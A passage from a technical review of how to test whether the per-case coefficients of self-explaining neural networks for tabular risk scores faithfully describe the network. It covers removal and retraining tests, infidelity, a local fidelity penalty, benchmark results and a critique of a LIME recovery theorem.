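A row with some real and some average values may not resemble any patient. If the score then drops, the network may have lost useful information, or it may be responding erratically to a strange input. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an image classifier that was 76.68% accurate on ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each picture, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a classifier they trained from scratch on pictures with 90% of the content missing reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there, and the original classifier could not use it.

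Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining after each removal, a procedure they named ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They used an explanation method to score the importance of every feature in each training and test case, replaced the top 10% (or 30%, and so on) with averages, trained new models on the altered data, and measured their accuracy. Accuracy should fall steeply if the explanation method is good. They trained five models per setting to average out differences between training runs. Several popular methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than a random choice of pixels.

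The main drawback of retraining is that the retrained model is not the one that produced the explanations. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. Their own artificial example shows how much the two models can differ. Only four of its 16 features contain a signal, but all 16 contain the same large disturbance. When the other twelve were removed first, accuracy held up with retraining but fell quickly without it. Hooker and colleagues took this fall for an error of the simpler test. However, a least-squares model can use the twelve features to subtract the disturbance, as in the example of the two readings whose difference recovers the signal, so removing them damages a model that relies on them. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance with the features that remain.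 ROAR therefore measures which information the remaining data cannot replace, which may differ from what the original model uses and so does not settle whether an explanation is faithful to it.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove that an explanation can improve its ROAR score by ignoring the model. In their example, the outcome equals the first of two coin flips. An informative explanation names the flip that is important to a given model, which is the first in half of the cases and the second in the other half. When ROAR removes the second flip, the retrained model can still predict perfectly. A rule that always names the first flip contains no information about any model, but it gets the best possible score because every retrained model then predicts no better than chance. With real images, Song and colleagues found that blurring the importance maps improved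 the ROAR result in 150 of 162 comparisons.

Retraining also allows the kind of code that feature selectors use. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that a new model can learn to recognize the class from the pattern of replaced pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) makes that pattern hard to see by filling each gap with a noisy mixture of the surrounding pixels. The results with and without retraining then agree well enough to skip the retraining. But the method depends on neighbouring pixels being alike, and table columns have no such neighbours.

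If a model is known to ignore some inputs, for example because an L1 penalty has eliminated them, Hooker and colleagues advise masking those inputs before retraining. Such inputs are harder to identify in a coefficient generator, because a generated coefficient of zero does not mean that the model ignores the input, as the second measurement in the (7, 0) network shows.

### Realistic replacements and masked training

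Instead of retraining, one can choose more realistic replacement values. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways of drawing them from data. A marginal replacement comes from a random patient. A conditional replacement comes from patients who share the values that the experimenter left in place, and the resulting average output is

E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

where S is the set of features that stay. The two give the same result only if the features are independent. Conditional replacement keeps the altered rows realistic, but it requires an estimate of how the missing features depend on the rest. With 20 measurements, there are about a million possible sets S. A more basic problem arises when the other measurements nearly determine the removed one. The replacement is then close to the original value, and the score hardly changes, even if the network uses nothing else.

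Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, tested language models on inputs where removed words were replaced with words sampled from a second model. Accuracy was regularly more than 10 percentage points lower than with the best method, which was usually inserting a special mask symbol or making the model ignore the position. They interpret lower accuracy as a sign that an input is less familiar to the model. This is uncertain for sampled words, because replacing words can leave a sentence fluent but change its meaning.

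They also questioned the usual form of the objection. They argued that, for a single trained model, there is no doubt that the output changed because the experimenter replaced the features. A model that had seen such inputs in training would be a different model. Unfamiliar inputs are a problem because the data never taught the model how to respond to them, so its response depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. If a classifier has learned from single words only, and the test replaces the word with a mask symbol, every result depends on an output that training never shaped, even though people who read the explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned.

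One remedy is to include masked inputs in training. Each text in a batch appears twice, once complete and once with only a random 5% to 50% of its words kept. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six data sets but raised it by up to 22.9 points on masked texts. Comprehensiveness was up to 24 points lower than for ordinary models, because part of the drop measured in those models had occurred only because masked texts were unfamiliar to them.

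A developer could train a coefficient generator on partly masked records in the same way, so that it learns coefficients for patients without a creatinine value. The developer has to choose this before training, so it does not help an auditor who wants to test an existing network. Hase and colleagues also do not claim that it removes all influence of the random starting weights.

### Agreement and validity

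Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, combine these considerations in a definition. An explanation is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the change Δ̂ that the explanation predicts differs from the observed change Δ by at most ξ, so |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ for every intervention in the family.
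- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions create.

The language model Steerling-8B is trained to reconstruct texts in which mask symbols replace some of the words. Because it saw masked words throughout training, masking a word is a valid way to remove it.

Under this definition, whether a coefficient generator's explanation is faithful depends on how a feature is removed. In the (7, 0) network, zeroing a coefficient changes the output exactly as predicted, so ξ can be 0. Replacing a measurement with 1 gives errors of 6 and 9, so agreement fails for any tolerance below 9. A claim of faithfulness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the intervention.

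Madsen and colleagues count exact agreement as an advantage of an additive concept layer like the one in their model, Steerling-8B. This is reasonable for their purpose, because users of the model can turn a concept up or down directly. But a doctor who wants to know how a lower creatinine value would change the score is asking about a change in the input.

Agreement can also be trivial when the intervention changes the input. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change in the output when a mask replaces it. Masking one word at a time must then confirm the explanation, because the explanation consists of the results of that test. Only removing several words together could contradict it.

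### Random rankings as a control

Removing any features tends to change the output, so the drop caused by removing the top-ranked features has to be compared with the drop caused by removing random ones. In *ERASER*, removing the words that a film-review classifier's attention weights ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.129 on average, against 0.058 for random words. On a task about reports of clinical trials, the drops were −0.002 and −0.001, so the attention weights did no better than chance. On a task with pairs of sentences, keeping only the words with the highest attention preserved the prediction less well than keeping random words (sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.583 against 0.487).

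A random control removes the same number of features in the same way, which accounts for much of the damage from unnatural inputs. But the control must resemble the ranking under test. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph, either as scattered pixels or as one random rectangle, and retrained. Accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels removed and 28% with a rectangle removed, although neither choice depended on the model. An explanation that highlights compact regions would therefore easily beat a control that removes scattered pixels, even if the explanation were uninformative.

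Hooker and colleagues added a control that ranks pixels with a simple edge detector, which uses the image but not the model. For tabular data, comparable controls are ranking features by their distance from the reference value and using one fixed ranking for all patients. If patient-specific coefficients do no better than the fixed ranking, this test shows no benefit from the generator.

Hase and colleagues used a stricter baseline, the best-scoring of up to about 1,000 random sets of words per text. This random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, and only a more systematic search that they designed consistently beat the random search. In small tables, an experimenter can find the best possible result by testing every subset. For example, 20 measurements have only 15,504 subsets of five, so the experimenter can try them all and see how close the explanation's top five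 come to the best.

### Redundant and interacting features

Removing one feature at a time can give a misleading result when either of two features is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose a score adds 10 points if at least one of two tests is positive, and 4 points if a third test is positive. A patient with three positive tests has a score of 14. A sensible set of coefficients is (5, 5, 4), which divides the 10 points equally between the first two tests. But changing either of those tests to negative has no effect, because the other is still positive. Changing each test alone therefore lowers the score by 0, 0 and 4, and the correlation between these drops and the coefficients is −1. If the experimenter also changes the tests in pairs and all together, the correlation between the drops and the summed coefficients over the seven combinations is 0.87.

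Removing features one at a time overstates their total effect when they matter only in combination. If a model adds 10 points to a score only when two tests are both positive, changing either positive result removes all 10 points. The two separate drops add up to 20 points, but changing both results together lowers the score by only 10.

The faithfulness correlation avoids this by comparing sums of contributions with drops for whole sets of features. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, write it, together with nine other removal scores, in a common notation:

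FC(x) = corr_I( Σ_{i∈I} s_i, f(x) − f(x∖I) )

where s_i is the importance of feature i, I runs over sets of features, and the drop stands for their more general measure of change. For 20 features this would take about a million runs per patient, so in practice one samples the sets.

Redundancy can also make two measures of faithfulness disagree. Suppose one explanation of the score of 14 names only the first test and another names only the third. Removing the first test changes nothing and removing the third lowers the score by 4, so comprehensiveness favours the third. With only the first test positive, the score is 10, a loss of 4. With only the third positive, it is 4, a loss of 10, so sufficiency favours the first. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* finds that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree with one another about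 which of two explanations is better. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible correlation for every collection of sets would also be best on all ten of their measures, but they have to assume that such an explanation exists.

### Comparisons on tabular data

Most of these scores originated in work on images and text. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, applied two of them to 32 data sets, with LIME, Kernel SHAP and single-feature ablation as the explanation methods. The models were logistic regression and two kinds of tree ensemble, without any neural networks. They grouped the results by how well the models predicted. The average faithfulness estimate in these groups was:

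| Method | Range of group averages |
|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 |

Ablation does so well largely because it replaces each feature with its average and records the change, which is almost the same procedure as the score itself. Pereira and colleagues recognize this overlap, which is milder than the one that arises when researchers test generated coefficients by zeroing them.

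Their other score, selectivity, is computed by removing features in order of importance, much like a deletion curve. The methods scored almost the same. In one typical group, the averages were 0.495 for LIME, 0.500 for Kernel SHAP and 0.488 for ablation. The comparison didn't include a random ranking, so we can't tell whether any of these scores is good. The three methods may have found equally useful rankings, or the order of removal may barely affect the score on these tables.

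Which explanation method ranks first also depends on the score used. *VARSHAP* (2025) proposes a method of the same name, which ranked first on one correlation-based score, but a version of Kernel SHAP often scored best on others, such as the faithfulness correlation. *CID* (2025) used comprehensiveness and sufficiency on tabular data, including heart-disease data, and notes that the predicted probability need not change steadily as more features are removed, because of interactions, correlations and non-linear effects. The result may therefore depend on how many features the experimenter removes.

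*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) tested four explanation methods on databases of linked tables. Three of them ranked the columns similarly and had similar removal scores. The fourth, which learns by shuffling columns, differed on both. Removal scores and agreement between rankings did not always match, and the paper recommends reporting both. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that without knowing the correct attributions, one can usually tell only that one method scores better than another. A generated coefficient allows a stricter test because it predicts by how many points the score will change.

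## Testing whether the coefficients predict nearby outputs

Removal tests replace a measurement with a reference value, which can be a large change. Claim (c), that a coefficient says how the score would change if a measurement changed, usually concerns smaller differences, such as a blood pressure five points lower. An experimenter can test it by freezing one patient's coefficients and using them to predict the network's output for a slightly different input:

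1. Run the network on a patient x and save the coefficients θ(x) and the intercept b(x).
2. Choose a nearby input x′.
3. Calculate b(x) + Σ θ_i(x)·x′_i, the score that the saved numbers predict for x′.
4. Run the whole network on x′, so that the generator produces new coefficients, and compare the two scores.

For the patient (2, 4), the network with coefficients (7, 0) outputs 14. If the first measurement rises by 0.1, the original coefficients predict 7 × 2.1 = 14.7, but the network generates a new coefficient of about 6.71 and outputs 14.1. If the second measurement rises by 0.1 instead, the original coefficients predict 14.0, but the network outputs 14.3. The explanation overstates the effect of the first measurement sevenfold and misses the effect of the second.

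Kadra and colleagues also froze the coefficients in their check on two crescent-shaped classes, but they compared the resulting line with the neighbours' true classes, so the check did not directly measure agreement with the network.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity, the score already used on removal tests, for any random change to the input. If I is the change and θ is the explanation, then

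infidelity = E[ (I·θ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

I·θ is the change the explanation predicts, f(x) − f(x − I) is the change that occurs, and E is the average over the changes the experimenter chose. For frozen coefficients, the difference inside the brackets is the same size as the error in step 4, because the patient's own score cancels. The table gives the infidelity of all four networks that compute x1 + 3·x2, averaged over the two steps of 0.1, after which the correct scores are 14.1 and 14.3.

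| Coefficients | Intercept | Predicted scores | Infidelity | Infidelity ÷ squared step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0 | 14.1 and 14.3 | 0 | 0 |
| (7, 0) | 0 | 14.7 and 14.0 | 0.225 | 22.5 |
| (5, 1) | 0 | 14.5 and 14.1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| (0, 0) | 14 | 14.0 and 14.0 | 0.05 | 5 |

An infidelity of 0.225 looks small only because the steps are small. With steps of 1, the same coefficients have an infidelity of 22.5. Hammer and colleagues therefore divide infidelity by the variance of the changes. The result, scaled infidelity, is essentially the squared error of the slopes. The last column of the table divides by the squared step instead. This gives half the sum of squared gaps between coefficients and slopes (the sums are 45, 20 and 10), because each step changes only one of the two measurements. If both measurements varied at once and independently, scaled infidelity would be the whole sum.

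### The choice of neighbours

The explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on which changes the experimenter tries. Yeh and colleagues proved this for several common choices:

- For very small changes to one measurement at a time, the best explanation is the gradient.
- For replacing one measurement at a time with zero, it is the set of coefficients whose contributions equal the drops from those replacements.
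- For changing the whole record to a single reference, it is any set of coefficients that correctly predicts the total change.
- For replacing random groups of measurements, with suitable weights for the sizes of the groups, the best contributions are the Shapley values. These average the effect of adding a feature over all the groups it could join.

If the reference is (0, 0), the coefficients (5, 1) correctly predict a total change of 14, so their infidelity is zero. With this reference, infidelity tests only whether the contributions add up to the total change. It tests claim (c) when the changes are small and affect the measurements separately or in varied combinations.

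The best coefficient also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. In the earlier example of a ReLU network, the coefficient of x1 jumps from 3 to 8 once x1 passes 3. For the patient (2, 4), a coefficient of 3 exactly predicts the effect of a 0.5 increase in x1 but is too low for an increase of 2. A coefficient of 5.5 would be exact for the increase of 2 but wrong for the increase of 0.5.

The direction of the step also matters. Along a step (d1, d2), the prediction error of the (7, 0) network is 6·d1 − 3·d2, which is zero whenever the second measurement changes by twice as much as the first. For the neighbour (2.1, 4.2), both the frozen coefficients and the network give 14.7. If all real patients lay on that line, a test that used only realistic neighbours would never detect the misleading coefficients. Conversely, exact slopes can fail the test in some directions. When a function contains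 the product x1·x2, its exact slopes correctly predict any change to one measurement alone but miss part of a change to both.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* separates three decisions in every such test: which inputs to compare, what counts as agreement, and how to combine the results. It argues that each decision should be justified by the setting in which people use the explanation. A doctor considering a treatment that lowers blood pressure by 10 points has reason to test steps of 10, but little reason to test steps of 0.01.

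### Penalizing the gap between coefficients and slopes

A developer can also train the network to pass the test. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted the coefficients of their self-explaining networks to behave like the slopes of the score with respect to the concepts h(x). Because those slopes are hard to calculate directly, they started from the chain rule:

slopes for the inputs = slopes for the concepts × J_h(x)

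J_h(x) is the matrix that shows how much each concept changes when each input changes. Putting the coefficients in place of the slopes for the concepts gives the penalty

L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ·J_h(x)‖

For example, suppose the only concept is pulse pressure, the systolic minus the diastolic blood pressure, so J_h is (1, −1). If the concept's coefficient is 0.5, the penalty is zero when the score rises by 0.5 per point of systolic pressure and falls by 0.5 per point of diastolic pressure. If the concepts are the raw measurements, J_h is the identity matrix, and the penalty is the distance between the coefficients and the gradient.

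The penalty also covers inputs that do not appear in any concept. If the generator uses age to set the coefficient of pulse pressure, the score has a slope with respect to age that θᵀ·J_h cannot match. The penalty is then nonzero even though the coefficient correctly describes how the score changes with blood pressure at a fixed age. For a network with a separate context, applying the penalty only to slopes with respect to the displayed features makes more sense.

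Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's formula has no intercept, so the penalty can be zero everywhere only if doubling all the measurements doubles the score. This follows from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, because a zero penalty means that the coefficients of the raw measurements equal the slopes for every input. Few medical risks follow such a rule, so training has to sacrifice some agreement between coefficients and slopes for accuracy. An intercept that varies with the patient removes this restriction.

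### The local fidelity penalty

Hammer and colleagues considered the gradient penalty for mesomorphic networks and gave two reasons against it. The first is that it requires differentiating twice, which uses a lot of memory and time on large tables with many features. One backward pass through the network calculates the slopes, and training must then differentiate the result of that pass to work out how the slopes depend on every weight. The second reason is that a deep network's output can fluctuate over tiny distances, so the slope at a single point may be a poor guide to the trend around it.

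Their local fidelity penalty applies the frozen-coefficient test during training instead. For each training case x, it creates K artificial neighbours by moving part of the way towards another case x′ nearby:

x̃_k = x + α_k·(x′ − x), with α_k drawn at random between 0 and 1

The method comes from SMOTE, a technique for generating extra cases of a rare class. Hammer and colleagues use it because the closest real cases in a table with many columns may still be far away. The penalty is the average squared error of the frozen coefficients at these neighbours:

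L_LFR = (1/K)·Σ_k ( f(x̃_k) − b(x) − Σ_j θ_j(x)·x̃_kj )²

Mixing the patient (2, 4) with another patient (4, 2) at α = 0.25 gives the neighbour (2.5, 3.5), which the network scores at 13. The coefficients (7, 0) predict 17.5, a squared error of 20.25. The intercept-only network predicts 14, a squared error of 1, and the coefficients (1, 3) predict exactly 13, so their error is zero. Calculating these errors requires extra runs of the network but no slopes with respect to the measurements. The full training loss is the prediction error plus λ times the L1 penalty plus γ times L_LFR.

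A similar, earlier method would not solve the problem of ambiguous coefficients. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) fits a new linear model to a network's outputs around each case and penalizes the error of that fit, which encourages the network to be nearly linear over short distances. All four networks in the example compute x1 + 3·x2, which is linear, so the penalty would be zero for all of them. Hammer and colleagues' penalty instead tests the coefficients that the network displays.

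The artificial neighbours have some drawbacks. Moving a quarter of the way from a non-smoker to a smoker creates a patient with a smoking value of 0.25, and there is no real outcome from which the network could learn that patient's score. Hammer and colleagues also choose x′ from the same class or, for a continuous outcome, from cases with a similar outcome. If the outcomes were identical, an intercept-only network could avoid the penalty. For instance, the patients (5, 3) and (2, 4) both have a score of 14, so a constant prediction of 14 is correct for both. In practice, similar outcomes seem to vary enough to prevent this, because the penalty did restore the coefficients in their synthetic experiment with an interaction.

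They choose γ by maximizing

S = 0.5·D + 0.5·R, with R = I(0)/(I(γ) + I(0))

where D is a measure of predictive performance, such as the AUROC, and I(γ) is the average penalty L_LFR on validation cases for a network trained with that γ. R is 0.5 without the penalty and 1 for perfect agreement. The selected networks typically had an R of 0.98 to 0.99, so their infidelity was only 1–2% of the original. However, a rise in R from 0.5 to 0.99 outweighs a loss of up to 0.49 in AUROC, so this rule almost always favours using the penalty. Hammer and colleagues report that accuracy and agreement mostly improved together in their experiments.

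### Results on synthetic benchmarks

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) designed XAI-Bench, a set of artificial data sets for testing explanations, in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. Experimenters know the exact distribution of the features, so they can calculate, for example, the average value of a missing feature given the others, which they could only estimate in real data. Hammer and colleagues used three types of outcome: a weighted sum of the features, a sum of curved functions such as cosines, and a piecewise function that jumps when a feature crosses a threshold.

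They tested mesomorphic networks with and without the local fidelity penalty, using TabResNet as the generator. For comparison, they ran LIME and SHAP on an ordinary TabResNet, and also assigned random numbers as coefficients. The scaled infidelities, averaged over ten training runs, were:

| Data | Random | LIME | SHAP | Network without penalty | Network with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.98 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
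| Non-linear | 6.00 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Piecewise | 8.81 | 3.20 | 4.38 | 3.95 | 0.13 |

On the piecewise data, the penalty reduced scaled infidelity by about 97%, from 3.95 ± 1.24 to 0.13 ± 0.06. The difference is far larger than the uncertainty.

The table lacks a useful control, an explanation in which every coefficient is zero. Its score can be estimated, although the paper does not do this. The random coefficients have a variance of 1, so each adds 1 on average to the squared error of a zero coefficient. XAI-Bench scales the outcome to a variance of 1, so if the features are independent, the squared slopes of the linear data add up to 1. The random score of 5.98 is therefore consistent with five features and an all-zero score of about 1. Subtracting 5 from the random score on the piecewise data gives an all-zero score of about 3.8. LIME's 3.20 is only slightly better than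 that, SHAP's 4.38 is worse, and the 3.95 of the network without the penalty is probably no better.

The estimate also helps explain a result for a simpler generator, a plain multilayer network (MLP). Its scaled infidelity on the linear data was 0.96 without the penalty and 0.07 with it. All-zero coefficients would score almost exactly 0.96, so without the penalty the MLP seems to have moved its whole prediction into the intercept, as it did in the synthetic experiment, even though the correct coefficients were the same for every case.

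The large improvement on the piecewise data did not carry over to other generators. Hammer and colleagues also tested the MLP, FT-Transformer (which applies attention to the columns of the table) and NODE (which combines soft decision trees). With the penalty, scaled infidelity fell from 4.47 to 3.45 for the MLP, from 19.11 to 3.61 for FT-Transformer and from 3.12 to 2.34 for NODE. The coefficients remained poor predictors of nearby outputs, so a developer who adds the penalty still has to test the trained network.

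### Training on the test

L_LFR is nearly the same quantity as infidelity, so it isn't surprising that networks trained to reduce it score well. Still, a network whose coefficients correctly predict nearby outputs for new patients has the property that claim (c) describes, whatever the reason. The comparison with LIME and SHAP is less informative than it looks, because those methods explained a different network, trained without this penalty. The penalty affects the network's outputs as well as its coefficients, so it can reduce the error by making the outputs smoother. Running LIME on the network trained with the penalty would show how much of the advantage comes from the generated coefficients. Hammer and colleagues also list no prediction errors for the benchmark networks, so some of them may have become flatter and less accurate.

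SHAP is at a further disadvantage in this comparison because it divides a score among the features instead of estimating slopes. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two types of explanation separately.

A more independent test would use neighbours unlike those used in training. An experimenter could change one measurement at a time, try steps of several sizes, or use pairs of real patients with different outcomes. If the coefficients still predicted the network's outputs, this would show that the network is locally linear in more places than between similar training cases.

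Hammer and colleagues' other scores are based on rankings or correlations, and the methods mostly overlapped on them. The clearest exception was the correlation with the Shapley values on the piecewise data, which rose from 0.34 to 0.81 with the penalty and was 0.82 for LIME. Monotonicity checks whether features change the output in the order of their importance, and a random order gets about half of the comparisons right by chance. The random coefficients scored best on this measure on both the linear and the piecewise data. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, random weights scored 0.525 on monotonicity, within the real methods' range of 0.517 to 0.562.

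Scores with the same name are not always comparable. Liu and colleagues define faithfulness as a correlation, and random weights scored 0.002 in one of their experiments. In Hammer and colleagues' results, random weights scored between 0.56 and 0.65, and some scores from the version with retraining exceeded 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The two papers must have calculated different quantities.

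Infidelity gives conflicting results for mesomorphic networks. In Kadra and colleagues' original XAI-Bench experiments, their network had the lowest infidelity of nine methods on the piecewise data, 0.008 against 0.132 for random weights. In 2026, the same type of network scored 3.95 against 8.81. The ratio between the two scores fell from about 16 to 2, which scaling alone can't explain because it would leave the ratio unchanged. The training settings differed, and XAI-Bench's version of infidelity moves features towards noisy average values instead of making small changes around the patient. A low infidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the features were changed.

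*OpenXAI* (2022), another benchmark for explanations, reports the criticism that models trained on XAI-Bench data may not follow the formulas that generated it. This matters for tests that compare an explanation with the formula, but not for infidelity, which compares the coefficients with the trained network's own outputs.

### Results on real data

Hammer and colleagues also trained networks on seven tabular data sets from OpenML, a public repository, choosing ones on which standard methods perform relatively poorly. As they increased γ, infidelity quickly fell to near zero on all seven. The next table gives the AUROC of the selected networks, logistic regression, and CatBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees.

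| Data set | Features | Logistic regression | CatBoost | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 20 | 0.784 | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.784 |
| Software defects | 21 | 0.782 | 0.772 | 0.749 | 0.783 |
| Blood donation | 4 | 0.734 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.717 |
| Credit card approval | 14 | 0.915 | 0.937 | 0.918 | 0.932 |
| Christine | 1,636 | 0.787 | 0.818 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| Jasmine | 144 | 0.825 | 0.849 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
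| Fabert | 800 | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Average | | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 0.818 |

The penalty raised the average AUROC by 0.010 and improved five of the seven results, so improving the coefficients did not generally reduce accuracy. Hammer and colleagues describe the results as competitive with the best tree-based methods. But plain logistic regression did slightly better on average, at 0.820. Its coefficients are the same for every case, so they predict exactly how any change affects the logit, without a penalty or a test. Generating separate coefficients for each case brought no average gain in accuracy on these data. The main exception is Jasmine, where the network with the penalty had the highest AUROC of all seven methods that Hammer and colleagues tried.

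On Christine, the AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.752 with the penalty. On both Christine and Fabert, the two widest tables, the selection rule chose γ = 20, although a smaller value such as 0.5 gave noticeably better results on the test cases. Hammer and colleagues attribute this to high variance in these data sets and suggest a longer search or averaging over several training runs. The number of cases may also matter. Hammer and colleagues list 414 for Christine, whereas Kadra and colleagues list 5,418.

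Low infidelity is also weaker evidence that the coefficients are right when a table has 1,636 columns. If the artificial neighbours of a case lie on lines towards 50 other cases, they test at most 50 independent directions. The coefficients could be badly wrong in every other direction without affecting the score, just as (7, 0) is correct for neighbours on one particular line.

### Slopes and the level of risk

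Correct slopes do not necessarily explain why a patient's score is high. Suppose a network adds 10 points when creatinine is above 2 mg/dl and nothing otherwise, and a patient's creatinine is 5 mg/dl. Small changes to that value don't affect the score, so the correct slope is zero. If the network displays a creatinine coefficient of zero and includes the 10 points in the intercept, it passes the local test. But the patient gets those points only because of high creatinine, and would lose them if the value fell to 1.

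A removal test with a reference value of 1 would reveal this. The reverse error can occur when a network is highly sensitive to a measurement that contributes almost nothing to the difference between this patient and an average one. A doctor can use the slope to predict what would happen if creatinine changed slightly, but needs a comparison with another patient to explain why the risk is high.

### The LIME recovery theorem

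Al-Shedivat and colleagues argue theoretically that built-in coefficients describe a network's local behaviour. Their theorem for contextual explanation networks with two classes states that if LIME samples its altered copies close to a case, the coefficients θ̂ it finds will be close to the coefficients θ* the network generated. The generator must be deterministic and L-Lipschitz, which means that changing the context changes the coefficients by at most L times as much. They conclude that the generated explanations share LIME's local faithfulness.

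The proof makes a further assumption that the theorem does not state. It draws K new sets of features x_k and K new contexts c_k independently of each other. It then fits a linear model to (x_k − x)·θ(c_k), the changes in the features multiplied by the coefficients for the new context. The least-squares solution is

θ̂ = M⁻¹·(1/K)·Σ_k a_k·a_kᵀ·θ(c_k), with a_k = x_k − x and M = (1/K)·Σ_k a_k·a_kᵀ

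This is a matrix-weighted average of the coefficients for nearby contexts. If the generator changes slowly, every θ(c_k) is close to θ*, and so is the average. The rest of the proof shows that with enough samples the features vary in every direction, so M has an inverse.

However, the network's score for an altered copy is x_k·θ(c_k), without the subtraction. The proof leaves out x·θ(c_k), the original features multiplied by the new coefficients. This term averages out over many samples, like random noise, if the contexts vary independently of the features. But when the generator reads the features themselves, as in a mesomorphic network, the context changes with every feature. The missing term then changes systematically with the features and accounts for the gap between coefficients and slopes.

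The (7, 0) network shows the difference. For the neighbour (2.1, 4), the proof's formula gives 0.1 × 6.71 = 0.67, a slope of about 7. LIME would instead record the network's real outputs:

| Input | (1.9, 4) | (2.1, 4) | (2, 3.9) | (2, 4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 14.3 |

The output rises by 0.2 when the first measurement increases by 0.2, and by 0.6 when the second increases by the same amount, so a linear fit gives coefficients of (1, 3). The generator meets the smoothness condition near this patient, where its coefficients change at most about 3.4 times as fast as the measurements. Smoothness is therefore not enough, and the theorem also requires a context that LIME can vary separately from the features or keep fixed.

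The proof's final bound is also weaker than the theorem's description suggests. It guarantees only that the probability of an error larger than t approaches zero as t goes to infinity, which is true of any random error that is always finite. A useful guarantee would show that the error shrinks as the neighbourhood shrinks. The formula for θ̂ supports such a guarantee for contextual networks, because if all sampled contexts lie within a distance r of the original, each θ(c_k) differs from θ* by at most L·r. If the context stays fixed, the network is exactly linear in the features, and a least-squares fit recovers its coefficients exactly.

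LIME uses only inputs and outputs, so with the same samples it gives (1, 3) for all four networks that compute x1 + 3·x2. As another version of the frozen-coefficient test, an auditor can run LIME on a coefficient generator and compare the result with the displayed coefficients. The samples have to vary the complete input, including everything the generator uses. If they vary only what the linear readout receives, LIME will return (7, 0) and appear to confirm the misleading explanation.

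## Testing consistency across similar patients, retrained models and time

Consistency tests compare explanations with one another, whereas removal tests and frozen-coefficient tests compare an explanation with the network's outputs. The explanations may be for two similar patients, for one patient at successive hours, or for one patient under two trained copies of the same network. If a repeated blood test gave a marginally different creatinine value and the creatinine coefficient changed from 3 to −2, a doctor could not rely on either coefficient, even though both sets of contributions add up to the score.

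### Similar patients

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability by searching around each patient for the input at which the coefficients change most, relative to the change in the concepts:

L̂(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

The result estimates the local Lipschitz constant, L in the condition that coefficients should change little when the concepts change little. It is 0 if the coefficients are the same throughout the neighbourhood. When the network uses raw measurements as its concepts, h(x) = x.

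The search may produce impossible patients, such as one with a tenth of a diagnosis. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore also define a version for finite samples, in which x′ must be another case in the data set, no more than ε away. This version is easy to calculate but weaker, because the worst neighbour may be missing from the sample and a patient with an unusual record may have no neighbours.

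The table gives both versions for the patient (2, 4) and the four networks that compute x1 + 3·x2. The search covers a very small neighbourhood, and the sample contains only one other patient, (4, 2).

| Coefficients | Intercept | Search nearby | Finite sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (7, 0) | 0 | 3.35 | 1.59 |
| (5, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The network with the whole score in its intercept does as well as the one with the correct coefficients, because the formula ignores the intercept. If the tester includes the intercept in the comparison, the search result for the last row rises from 0 to 3.16, while the first row stays at 0.

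In the 2018 experiments, self-explaining networks were consistently and substantially more stable than LIME, SHAP and several gradient-based methods. On one handwritten digit, noise that changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.0001 visibly changed the post-hoc explanations. A stronger gradient penalty made the generated coefficients more stable on the COMPAS and breast-cancer data. This generally meant trading accuracy for stability, although the penalty often raised accuracy too. On the digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a reproduction of the 2018 work with public code, found a larger loss of accuracy than the original reported and concluded that the model rarely generates good explanations.

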